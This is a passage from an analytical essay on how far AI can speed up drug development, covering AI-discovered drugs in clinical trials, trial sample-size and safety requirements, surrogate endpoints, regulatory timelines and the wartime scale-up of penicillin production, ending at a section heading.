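AlphaFold is the best-known case of AI taking over a research task. Working out a few protein structures could once take a PhD student years. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted structures for nearly every protein in the human body.

A 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. This suggests that the predictions encouraged laboratory work instead of replacing it, although the scientists who adopted the tool may already have been more productive. It is too early to see an effect on approved medicines, because a project that began with an AlphaFold structure in 2021 would normally need until the 2030s to produce one.

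A 2025 protein-design contest shows more directly how much work remains once a structure is known. The company Adaptyv Bio asked entrants to design proteins that would attach to a protein of the deadly Nipah virus. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the company tested 1,026 designs, of which 99 attached to the target but none neutralised the virus. Results varied widely by method, and eight of the nine designs from Mosaic, which combines several AI tools with expert tuning, attached. AI had therefore made it much easier for skilled users to find a protein that binds to the target, but a useful treatment must also have an effect after binding.

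Scientists' accounts suggest that work is piling up at the testing stage. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking, as the earlier ones get easier.

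Users estimated these figures themselves, in a study partly run by companies that sell AI. Seven hours is also a modest saving. If a scientist with a forty-hour week spent all seven hours on more of the same work, output would rise by about a fifth.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

The most widely cited figures come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a Boston Consulting Group analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024). They searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies and found 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind their success rates. Phase I trials succeeded for 21 of the 24 candidates that had finished them, or 87.5 per cent, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 per cent. Phase II trials succeeded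 for four of the ten that had finished them, which is about normal for the industry.

With samples this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 68 to 97 per cent in Phase I and from 12 to 74 per cent in Phase II. Chance alone probably does not explain the good Phase I results. The Phase II results are consistent with a large improvement, no improvement or a worse record than usual.

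AI may help more in Phase I because that phase mainly tests the molecule, including whether the body absorbs and tolerates it. These are largely questions of chemistry, for which AI has plenty of data. Phase II tests whether acting on the drug's target helps people with the disease. Santoro (2026) argues in ProMarket that AI has largely solved the problem of wrong molecules but has made barely any progress on the problem of wrong biological hypotheses.

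But Jayatunga and colleagues' choice of sample may have inflated the Phase I figure. They included existing drugs for which AI had found a new use, and many such drugs have already passed safety tests. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the results came from company announcements, and that companies use the label "AI-discovered" for anything from one AI-assisted step to a whole AI-driven programme. The sample also leaves out large pharmaceutical companies' own AI projects.

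The Boston Consulting Group estimates that AI roughly doubles a candidate's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10 per cent to 9–18 per cent, if Phase III success rates stay at their usual level. If patients for the later trials are scarce, the number of new medicines would not double, because the candidates that reach those trials would succeed no more often than before. Companies would save the cost of some failed Phase I trials, but these are the cheapest, averaging about $4 million each. Santoro puts the cost of a Phase II trial at about $13 million and a Phase III trial at $20 million, often far more.

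IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports a newer count, presented at a large cancer conference, of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials. Sixty of them had completed Phase I.

Among individual drugs, rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has the most encouraging mid-stage result. AI helped both to choose its target and to design the molecule, so trials of the drug test both. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China, in which patients tolerated the drug well and higher doses worked better. However, 71 patients are too few to establish whether it works. The scientists who published the result in *Nature Medicine* wrote, as quoted by IntuitionLabs, that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others.

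Several prominent candidates have failed. Recursion dropped its lead drug, REC-994, in 2025 after early signs of a benefit did not last. Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that a drug Verge Genomics found using AI for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Exscientia ended a programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of the same type would do little. Most drug candidates fail, so a handful of failures is weak evidence of whether AI drugs do better or worse than others.

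All these trials also tested drugs found with older technology. A drug that had finished Phase II by 2023 came out of research done years earlier, often before AlphaFold's predictions were available and always before the AI agents of 2026. The trial record is therefore fair evidence about the first generation of AI drug companies, but much weaker evidence about current systems' abilities, and weaker still about the "powerful AI" in Amodei's forecast.

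### Zasocitinib in Phase III

The AI-assisted drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The biotech company Nimbus discovered it, and the Japanese company Takeda is developing it. It blocks TYK2, a protein that promotes inflammation.

In two Phase III trials, Takeda compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill sold as Otezla. Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026) reports that after 16 weeks about 70 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, and between 52 and 61 per cent had improved by at least 90 per cent on a standard severity scale. The drug beat both the placebo and apremilast by margins that chance would very rarely produce. AJMC (2026) reports that serious adverse events, whether or not the treatment caused them, occurred in 3 per cent of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5 per cent on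 apremilast and under 1 per cent on the placebo.

In June 2026 Takeda announced that zasocitinib had also beaten Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same protein. More than a third of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over twice the share on Sotyktu (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The FDA is reviewing zasocitinib and should decide by mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, 2026, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*). As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

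These are strong results, but people disagree about how much credit AI should get. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, which chemists used long before the current boom. Sotyktu had also shown that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis. So zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target, which matters to patients, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can find targets that nobody has tried.

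The label has caused similar confusion about Moderna's cancer vaccine. Machine learning contributed to the vaccine, but some people in the technology industry have presented it as an AI discovery. The newsletter Transformer calls that a huge stretch, because scientists had begun the preclinical work years before ChatGPT appeared.

### Why human data are scarce

To choose better targets, an AI system would need to learn how molecular changes affect the whole human body. AlphaFold had an easier task and much better data. Structural biologists had spent decades adding their results to the Protein Data Bank in a standard format. DeepMind's researchers knew what form the answer should take and could check their predictions against experimental results.

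Nothing like this exists for cancer, a name for over 200 diseases. As Transformer explains, measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so a biopsy shows a changing tumour at only one moment. The outcomes that matter most, such as how long patients live, take years to observe. Researchers can expose cells in dishes, but not people, to thousands of untested compounds.

Clinical trials produce the most relevant data, and much of it goes to waste. Abhishaike Mahajan works at Noetik, a start-up that uses AI to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug. In the *Asterisk* interview *AI After Drug Development*, he says that trial teams may collect a tumour sample, measure the one or two markers they care about and then discard the sample. If they keep it, outsiders often struggle to get access, and companies are reluctant to share data with one another.

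Researchers can now produce much more data from cells. Tahoe-100M, a public dataset released in 2025, covers over 50 types of cancer cell and more than 1,100 drugs. Developers use datasets like this to train "virtual cells", AI models that predict how a cell will respond to a drug. Researchers still need to check these predictions in laboratory experiments, and on several tests the models do worse than smaller, specialised ones. A more basic problem, which follows from Scannell and Bosley's argument, is that even a model that perfectly predicts how cells in a dish respond will be a poor guide to patients if the cells themselves are a poor guide.

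Scannell also argued that much of the published biomedical literature may be wrong or irrelevant, and that laboratory models that are poor at identifying good drugs are unlikely to produce reliable training data. He expected AI to help with drug chemistry but to have only a modest near-term effect on the industry's overall productivity.

### The case that AI will predict better

Optimists can accept nearly all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. If the industry's main weakness is poor prediction, it needs better predictors, and machine learning is a way to build them. Scannell and Bosley's own model implies that even a small improvement in prediction would be very valuable. The molecules that AI already supplies cheaply would also become more useful if AI could predict which of them work.

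In a 2022 essay, Markov Bio develops this view. It accepts that medicine has not yet sped up as much as its research tools have improved, and argues that this is because biologists have used the tools to build models people can understand, when they should have trained machine-learning systems to predict and control cells directly. The data for training such systems are growing quickly. Reading a billion letters of DNA cost about $100 in 2010 and close to $1 by 2022, and the number of cells in a typical single-cell study has grown tenfold about every three years. Markov Bio expects prediction to keep improving with more data, as it has in other areas of AI. But sequencing also became far cheaper during the decades of Eroom's law, so faster progress in medicine depends on the new methods getting more out of the data than the old ones did.

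Mahajan cites an early example, Artera AI, which trained a system on stored samples from other companies' Phase III trials to predict which men with prostate cancer will benefit from a hormone-blocking therapy. The FDA has authorised the system. Mahajan hopes that similar methods could cut the failure rate of cancer drugs from 95 to 70 per cent by matching each drug to the patients it can help, which would produce six times as many successes from the same number of candidates. He concedes that it is "not obviously true" that any of this work has produced results yet.

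Predicting who will respond to a drug that already works is easier than predicting whether a new drug will work at all. For prostate cancer, Artera AI could learn from thousands of patients whose outcomes doctors already knew. For Alzheimer's disease, where almost every drug has failed, a new system would have very few successes to learn from or be tested against. AI might help fill this gap by designing better experiments, as Amodei expects of his "virtual biologist". But researchers will have to check a system's predictions against results in humans before they know it predicts them well, so progress should come sooner for diseases in which a trial gives a clear answer within months.

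## Human trials: patients, sites and waiting time

In a February 2026 interview, Amodei and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed whether human trials would delay drugs designed by a very capable AI. Patel said that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei replied that he had made the same point, and that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials cheaper and more common, answered in Asimov Press that a trial's success rate is different from its speed. She quoted Amodei as predicting that trials will take one year. Patel suggested that figure in the interview, but Amodei's 2024 essay does allow about a year for a very effective drug to go through the whole process.

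Teslo uses "speed" to mean the calendar time a trial takes. Recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals takes as long for a drug that is almost sure to work as for one that will probably fail. But Amodei's argument is mainly about how strongly a drug works, because he blames slow trials largely on weak drugs. A company might need a huge trial to prove that a drug helps a little, even if it was already nearly certain of that, but a small trial could be enough to prove that a drug cures most patients.

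Teslo also separates trials by purpose. Large Phase III trials mainly establish whether a drug works well enough to approve. Small early trials mainly show researchers how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds, which helps them design the next drug.

AI is still a long way from being able to tell which drugs will work, the point at which some people expect validation to become a formality. Only about 40 per cent of AI-discovered drugs pass Phase II, according to ProMarket. Teslo argues that AI will not get close to certainty without much more human data, and that this data has to come from trials. She may overstate this, because genetic studies and medical records also contain human data. But for a target that nobody has tried, AI can learn how patients respond only as fast as new trials produce results.

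### Osteoporosis and the cost of proof

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which makes bones weak and easily broken. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like that of many women after menopause, and drugs that help the rats usually help women. Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 57.8 per cent across all diseases. Yet Teslo counts only two drug candidates in late-stage development for a disease that affects more than 10 million Americans.

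She blames the size of the trials. Even among people at high risk, few break a bone in any one year, and luck, age and falls all affect who does. Phase III trials therefore typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

*Proxy Praxis*, a case study from the Washington think tank IFP, describes the drug company Merck's programme for odanacatib, a drug that strengthens bone. The programme lasted 12 years, enrolled more than 16,000 women and cost about $1.6 billion in today's money. The drug met its targets for effectiveness, but Merck abandoned it after a further analysis found a higher risk of stroke. A company can therefore lose a large investment even when its drug is effective. But a trial with a few hundred women would probably have missed the stroke risk, which is a good reason to run large trials.

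Trial costs probably don't fully explain the lack of new drugs. Scannell and Bosley's theory fits this case too, because a good animal model led to good drugs, which became cheap and left companies with less reason to look for more. Existing treatments also make trials larger. Mary Bouxsein of Harvard Medical School pointed out in 2008 that a new drug has to improve on partly effective ones, and that it takes very large trials to detect small improvements in something as rare as a fracture. Few patients took romosozumab, a new drug approved in 2019, because of its cost, the injections and a warning about heart risks. A company deciding whether to start a trial would consider those disappointing sales as well as the cost of the trial.

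### How many patients a trial needs

A standard formula shows how much a stronger drug would help. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* explains that in a trial that counts deaths, fractures or similar events, the power to detect a difference depends on the number of events and not on the number of participants. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations* gives the version that Schoenfeld published in 1983:

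events needed = (z₁ + z₂)² / [p(1 − p) × (ln HR)²]

HR is the hazard ratio, the risk of an event at any moment on the new drug divided by the risk on the comparison treatment. The share of participants who get the new drug is p. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

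With two equal groups, the number of events a trial needs is 31.4 divided by (ln HR)², where HR is the hazard ratio. A trial of a drug that cuts risk by 20 per cent, a hazard ratio of 0.8, needs about 630 events. If the drug cuts risk by 60 per cent, the trial needs about 37. A similar formula, usually credited to Freedman, gives 636 and 43, so the choice of formula makes little difference.

The number of participants then depends on how common the event is. The table shows the formula's results for one-year trials of a fast disease and a slow one, assuming nobody drops out.

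| Cut in risk | Events needed | Participants if half the comparison group has an event within a year | Participants if 2% of the comparison group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,830 | 5,900 | 149,000 |
| 20% | 630 | 1,360 | 35,000 |
| 40% | 120 | 290 | 7,500 |
| 60% | 37 | 100 | 2,700 |

These numbers support Amodei. In both kinds of disease, a drug that cuts risk by 60 per cent needs less than a tenth as many participants as one that cuts it by 20 per cent. A smaller trial also finishes sooner because recruitment takes less time. A company that can enrol 20 patients a month needs five months to find 100 patients and more than five and a half years to find 1,360. Researchers can also plan to check the results partway through and stop early if the benefit is overwhelming, as Teslo acknowledges.

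The table also shows why osteoporosis trials are so large. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent and a drug cuts it by 20 per cent, a company would need 35,000 people for one year or about 12,000 for three, which is within the range Teslo gives. If the drug cut the risk by 60 per cent, the company would need about 900 people for three years. Real trials may need more people to measure hip fractures separately or look for side effects.

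A company can recruit more people to finish a trial sooner, but only up to a point. The formula assumes that the drug lowers risk by the same proportion from the first day, but many drugs need time to act. Even an effective drug for preventing dementia in healthy 60-year-olds might make no visible difference for years, because hardly any of them would develop dementia in that time without it.

### The minimum for safety

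A trial must also look for harm, and side effects are no easier to find when a drug works better. Regulators in the US, Europe and Japan agreed in 1994 on common minimums, which appear in the FDA's guideline *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). The guideline covers drugs taken for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. A company should normally have given the drug to about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure*, the European regulator's page on the guideline, still lists it as in effect.

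The figure of 100 people comes from a calculation. If 3 per cent of patients had a serious reaction within a year, a group of 100 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of having none. A year without serious reactions in a group that size is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is no higher than 3 per cent. That is weak reassurance for a pill that millions of people may take. The guideline also accepts that trials will not usually measure harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

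Amodei's timeline of one year from start to finish is too short for a daily pill against a chronic disease under current US rules. Regulators want one-year safety results before they approve such a drug. Even if the early trials took only six months and the review another six, the total would be two years, not counting recruitment.

His estimate is more realistic for diseases that kill quickly, which this guideline does not cover, and for emergencies such as Covid-19. The guideline is not legally binding, and it accepts fewer participants when few people have the disease. But it may require more than the usual number when the benefit is small, when only some of the people treated will benefit, or when the evidence of benefit is indirect. A preventive drug for healthy people, such as the one Amodei expects against Alzheimer's disease, could need more participants for these reasons.

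A reader of Teslo's essay at Asimov Press objected that nobody would need 15 years of studies if every patient on a miracle drug were perfectly healthy within months. This seems right about proving the drug's benefit. Regulators could approve the drug and keep watching for late side effects, as they already do with other medicines. Patients with a fatal disease would probably accept that risk, but healthy people would have less reason to.

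### Measuring bone density instead of fractures

Researchers can shorten some trials by changing what they measure. A clinical endpoint is an outcome that matters to the patient, such as a fracture, and a surrogate endpoint is an earlier measurement, such as bone density, that regulators accept in its place. On 19 December 2025 the FDA (2025) accepted the change in hip bone density after 24 months as a surrogate for fractures in Phase III trials for women with osteoporosis after menopause.

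SABRE, the group of academics behind this decision, had started work 12 years earlier. Doctors had used bone density since the 1980s and almost every osteoporosis trial had recorded it, so the group didn't have to discover anything new. The University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development* reports that the group analysed 52 trials with more than 160,000 patients.

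IFP explains why the work took so long. The data belonged to many companies and research groups, and some datasets had changed hands in mergers, so the team had to track down each dataset and negotiate legal terms for it. The team finished the main analysis by 2018, then spent seven years in the FDA's approval process for new measurements. Its total budget was about $2 million, less than half a per cent of the cost of a large fracture trial. Companies had little reason to pay more, because any competitor could use the new endpoint for free once the FDA accepted it.

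Dennis Black, one of the group's leaders, said that more staff to obtain and organise the data would have sped up the project. AI agents could now do much of that work, but they could not have made companies share their data or the FDA decide sooner.

The new endpoint will probably save more money than time. IFP cites estimates that trials could shrink to 500 to 1,000 patients, take under 18 months and cost less than $100 million. But the FDA accepted a measurement taken at 24 months and says fracture trials take two to five years, so some trials will be hardly any shorter. A trial of 500 people would also fall well short of the 1,500 in the safety guideline, unless the company had treated many others in earlier trials. The guideline also lists surrogate endpoints as a reason to require more safety data.

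A surrogate can also mislead. In the 1990s a trial found that fluoride made bones denser without preventing fractures, because it changed the bone's chemistry and made it more brittle. IFP considers fluoride an exception, since nearly all other osteoporosis drugs work through the cells that build or break down bone. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the density measure is valid for drugs that work in different ways. But all this evidence comes from drugs already tested. If AI finds a drug that makes bone denser in an entirely new way, regulators will have to ask again whether denser bones are stronger.

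The problem is greatest for drugs against ageing. Amodei suggests that researchers in this field most need a reliable measure of ageing that drugs cannot improve without also improving health. To validate such a measure, they would have to show that people whose scores improve also live longer, which could take decades. SABRE had 52 completed trials to draw on, but researchers on ageing have nothing comparable.

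### How waiting time steers research

The length of trials also affects which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo supports this point with a study of cancer research published in 2015. The working-paper version, *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013), compared patients' survival times for different cancers with the number of trials for each cancer. Longer survival usually means a longer trial, because researchers must wait for deaths to see whether a drug prevents them. For example, one trial for advanced prostate cancer took three years, while another for early prostate cancer took 18 years.

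Companies have a particular reason to avoid the longer trials. They usually file for a patent when they discover a drug, and the patent lasts 20 years from filing, so each year of testing leaves one year less to sell the drug without competition. If AI shortened trials by a year, the company would gain a year of protected sales, but it would gain none from time saved before the patent filing.

Budish and colleagues gathered records of US-registered cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 and divided them into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer. Groups with five-year survival ten percentage points higher had 8.7 per cent fewer trials on average. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, about 6,000 for cancers still confined to one place, and fewer than 500 for cancer prevention.

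This pattern could mean that early cancers are harder to study or that drugs for them sell less well. To test this, the three researchers looked at blood cancers, for which the FDA often accepts blood-cell counts as a surrogate for survival. In a sample of 39 drug approvals, 92 per cent of those for blood cancers used a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53 per cent for other cancers. Blood cancers had 112 per cent more trials than other cancers with similar survival, and blood cancers with longer survival did not have fewer trials.

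Blood cancers had more trials only where a surrogate would save a company time, not where patients died quickly. If they had attracted more trials because they were scientifically easier, they should have had more in both cases. This makes the researchers' explanation more convincing, although blood cancers may still differ from other cancers in ways that matter only at the early stages.

Teslo describes the 112 per cent as extra private investment, but it is a count of trials, including publicly funded ones. In the study's separate comparison of public and private trials, a ten-point rise in survival went with 8.6 per cent fewer publicly funded trials, and privately funded trials fell by a further 4.4 per cent. About half the records did not name a sponsor, so these figures are less certain. The study also found that all six drugs the FDA had approved to prevent cancer had relied on either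 a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

The researchers estimate that shortening the wait for a new treatment by one year would raise research investment by 7 to 23 per cent. They also estimate that US patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits. The second estimate is rough because it assumes that more research would have helped patients with other cancers as much as it helped those with blood cancers.

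If AI produces many more promising drugs, companies will probably test the ones with quick trials first. Patients with advanced cancer could benefit years before people who hope to avoid cancer or dementia. Cheaper drug discovery alone would not reduce this imbalance, but better surrogate endpoints or public funding for long trials would.

### Hospitals, recruitment and review

Even a well-designed trial can lose months to administration. The company has to choose hospitals, sign contracts with them, get ethical approval and deliver the drug. It then has to find eligible patients who are willing to join and, at the end, assemble thousands of pages of results for the regulator.

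AI already helps drugmakers choose hospitals for trials. Aaj News' *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a 14,000-person trial of a cholesterol drug that Novartis began in 2023. The company says that choosing sites usually takes four to six weeks, and that AI reduced this to a two-hour meeting. But six weeks is only a little over 1 per cent of a ten-year development programme, the median length IQVIA gives for 2025.

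Choosing the right hospitals could save more time later, because some recruit much faster than others. Novartis finished enrolment only 13 patients above its target, which suggests it had good control over recruitment but does not show how much time AI saved. The investor Jorge Conde calls enrolment a "leaky funnel" because people drop out at every stage, and he has put money into a start-up that uses AI to contact, inform, screen and schedule potential participants. If AI found twice as many suitable patients at each hospital, it could halve the time needed to fill a trial, but it could not shorten the follow-up after the last patient joins.

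The drug company GSK wants to speed up all its trials by 15 per cent with AI and other digital tools. If it did so across ten years of development, each drug would reach patients more than a year earlier. So far, GSK reports saving about £8 million on late-stage studies of an asthma drug, which is small compared with the cost of such studies. Thirteen drug and biotech companies told Reuters that AI was taking weeks off recruitment, site selection and paperwork. These are the companies' own estimates. The analyst Brendan Smith said in January 2026 that investors might have to wait one to three years to measure any effect on drug development.

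The last step is the regulator's review, which already takes less than ten months in the US. In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher scheme that aims to review selected drugs in one or two months. Saving eight months would help waiting patients, but most of the ten years would remain. The greater danger is that reviews get slower. In his interview with Patel, Amodei worried that AI would discover drugs so quickly that the approval "pipeline will get jammed up".

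Drug companies could run out of money for trials before the FDA runs out of reviewers. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* reports that Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, once offered a large company a promising drug from a university. The company replied that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. This is a single second-hand story, and Liu's business depends on making trials cheaper. But it is consistent with the cost of osteoporosis trials, and it suggests that some companies already have more candidates than they can test.

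### Different rules in different countries

Rules can change how soon a trial starts. In Australia, a company can begin most early trials once an ethics committee approves them, and only has to notify the national regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trial. In the US, a company needs ethics board approval and must also submit an application to the FDA. Teslo reports that Australian hospitals can begin giving patients a new drug about twice as fast, although this figure comes from informal interviews with people in the industry.

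This saves little time on any one drug, because the large trials that come later take just as long. It could matter more for small trials that researchers learn from. Suppose a team runs five of them in a row, and each takes four months to set up and six months to run. Halving the set-up time would save ten of the fifty months, and the team would get each result sooner. Teslo proposes that the US adopt a similar system for most Phase I trials of small-molecule drugs, while the FDA keeps its power to intervene in riskier cases such as new gene therapies.

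China has been shortening the wait too. Since 2018, companies there have been able to begin a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, and in 2025 the regulator introduced a 30-working-day track for some innovative drugs. Hospital researchers can also start some small studies with their own hospital's approval, which gives developers early results in people. The formal wait at the FDA is only 30 days, so official deadlines explain little of the difference between countries. The work companies must do before applying and the time hospitals take to get ready probably matter more.

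The FDA has also moved ahead of its own procedures. In July 2025 it let the company EnteraBio use bone density as the main measure in a Phase III osteoporosis trial, five months before it accepted the measure for everyone. IFP welcomes the result but criticises the use of private negotiation, which the formal programme was meant to replace. Bone density is the only surrogate endpoint to have completed that programme in nearly a decade.

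Amodei wants reform to go further. He expects many drugs to have very clear safety and benefits, and thinks they may not need all the procedures that regulators designed for drugs that barely work. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns that companies will use faster discovery to argue for shorter or smaller trials, or in some cases for no traditional effectiveness trial. But nobody can be sure which drugs work well before testing them in a trial. Regulators could set the same standard of proof for every drug and let a trial end as soon as it meets that standard and the safety minimum. Drugs that work well would then get through quickly, while weaker ones would still need large trials, as they do now.

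## Manufacturing: penicillin, Covid-19 vaccines and weight-loss drugs

A drug that works in trials helps few people if nobody can make enough of it. A process that works in a flask may fail in a large tank, and every batch has to be equally pure. Penicillin, the Covid-19 vaccines and the new weight-loss drugs all ran short after researchers had good evidence that they worked. More research would have eased some of these shortages, but easing others took factories and materials.

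### Penicillin before mass production

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, returned from holiday to find mould growing on a dish of bacteria, with a clear zone around it where the bacteria had died. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, the mould's juice killed many harmful bacteria, but Fleming's assistants could not isolate the unstable substance responsible, penicillin. His 1929 paper mentioned medical uses only in passing. The biochemist Harold Raistrick also tried and failed to purify penicillin. For the next ten years it was useful mainly to bacteriologists, for separating mixed cultures.

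Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began serious work on purifying penicillin at Oxford in 1939. Their team needed up to 500 litres of mould broth a week, so it grew the mould in baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins. In 1940 Florey showed that penicillin protected mice from a deadly infection. In February 1941 the team treated Albert Alexander, a policeman whose scratch from a rose bush had led to huge abscesses on his face and lungs. He improved remarkably within days, but the penicillin ran out and he died.

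Until 1939, a lack of research held penicillin back. Few people worked on it, and none of them could purify it. Norman Heatley of the Oxford team eventually did so by drawing it out of the broth into a solvent and then back into water, which required no new industry. A colleague removed the remaining impurities with a recently invented laboratory technique, so some of the delay may have been unavoidable. Still, more research capacity would probably have helped most in these years. By 1941, doctors had good evidence that penicillin worked but very little of the drug to give patients.

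### The Peoria laboratory and the deep tanks

The war was taking up all of Britain's chemical industry, so Florey and Heatley flew to the United States in the summer of 1941. Officials sent them to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialised in fermentation. The laboratory had been looking for uses for corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling, and tried it in nearly everything it fermented. Adding it to the mould's food raised the penicillin yield tenfold by late November, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *The Rescue of Penicillin*, and milk sugar roughly doubled it again. Even so, by March 1942 American companies had made only enough penicillin to treat one patient.

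The mould needs air, so the Oxford team had grown it on the surface of shallow broth. A deep tank could hold far more mould if someone found a way to stir the broth and pump sterile air through it. But the Oxford strain produced only traces of penicillin under those conditions. The Peoria staff tested other strains until they found one that did better, then asked for soil samples from around the world. The most productive strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe at a Peoria fruit market. Researchers elsewhere exposed it to X-rays and then to ultraviolet light to create mutants that produced still more.

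Companies had their own problems to solve, and John Smith, a manager at Pfizer, described the mould as temperamental. The corn-steep liquor foamed badly when air bubbled through it, until the drug company Squibb found a chemical that stopped this. The tanks needed new cooling and mixing systems. Purification could destroy two-thirds of the penicillin, and freeze-drying eventually gave the best results.

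So a large part of the scale-up was research. Scientists had to find better nutrients, breed better moulds and work out why large tanks behaved differently from flasks. More researchers, or AI systems able to plan experiments, might have solved some of these problems sooner, but they would still have had to grow the mould to test each change.

Companies also had to build plants to make penicillin. In *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers*, Flavell-While describes how the chemist Jasper Kane persuaded Pfizer to use deep tanks. The company could not easily get new ones in wartime, so it risked tanks it was already using to make other profitable products. Smith also feared that a competitor would find a cheaper method after Pfizer had invested millions. Pfizer bought an old ice factory in Brooklyn, and its engineer John McKeen searched nearby states for second-hand boilers and lifts. His staff worked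 16-hour days and had the plant running in four months.

Flavell-While dates the opening to March 1943, but the American Chemical Society dates it to March 1944. The later date fits better with national output, which rose sharply in 1944.

In 1943 the US War Production Board took charge of increasing penicillin production. It considered more than 175 companies, chose 21 and gave them top priority for construction materials and other supplies. A footnote in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983) records that thirteen companies built plants at their own expense, four had full government funding and two used both. For most of these companies, access to scarce materials may have mattered more than public money.

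American companies made 21 billion units of penicillin in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945, a more than 300-fold increase in two years. The government let ordinary pharmacies sell it from March 1945, four years after Alexander's death. By 1949 annual output had reached 133,229 billion units, and the price of 100,000 units had fallen from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents.

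### Where the expertise came from

Penicillin is one of the main examples in the Mechanize essay, which argues that medicine has to wait for a larger economy. Barnett and colleagues write that engineers scaled up production with expertise developed to make explosives, aviation fuel and rubber for the war. Histories of penicillin give much more credit to food processing and agricultural research.

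Pfizer had learned fermentation by making citric acid, an ingredient of soft drinks. Manufacturers got citric acid from lemons, many of them Italian, until the First World War disrupted the supply. James Currie, a government scientist who had studied how to make it from a mould, joined Pfizer, which began production in 1923. Kane and a colleague later worked out how to grow the mould in deep tanks by stirring the mixture and bubbling air through it. Penicillin also comes from a mould, so producing it posed the same basic problem. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) reports that the War Production Board looked for experience with fermentation and biological products when it chose companies.

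Barnett and colleagues are partly right about the war industries. The chemical engineer Margaret Hutchinson Rousseau, for example, worked on plants for synthetic rubber and aviation fuel as well as penicillin. Engineers like her knew how to design large plants, whatever the product, but the knowledge of how to keep a mould alive and productive in a tank came from elsewhere.

Their broader point is stronger than their example. Penicillin did depend on industries built for other purposes, and Britain could not mass-produce its own discovery because it had no industrial capacity to spare. But American companies were using mould to make citric acid throughout the 1930s, when nobody could purify penicillin. A larger economy would have done little for patients in those years, but a better chemist might have helped them a great deal.

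Chemists were less successful during the war. The Committee on Medical Research, the US agency that coordinated the medical war effort, at first thought that building the molecule from simpler chemicals was more likely to lead to mass production than growing mould. It funded this research heavily, and by the end of 1943 the programme included most of the leading American drug companies and two universities. Some companies hesitated to invest in fermentation because a successful synthesis would have made their tanks worthless. But the chemists did not settle the structure of penicillin until 1945 and found no practical way to synthesise it before the war ended.

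Much more capable chemists might have synthesized penicillin in the 1940s, but the failure is still evidence against assuming that clever people or machines can quickly find a way around any scarce input. The experts misjudged which of the two methods would work first, and soldiers had penicillin on D-Day because the government and companies had pursued both.

### What the war programme left behind

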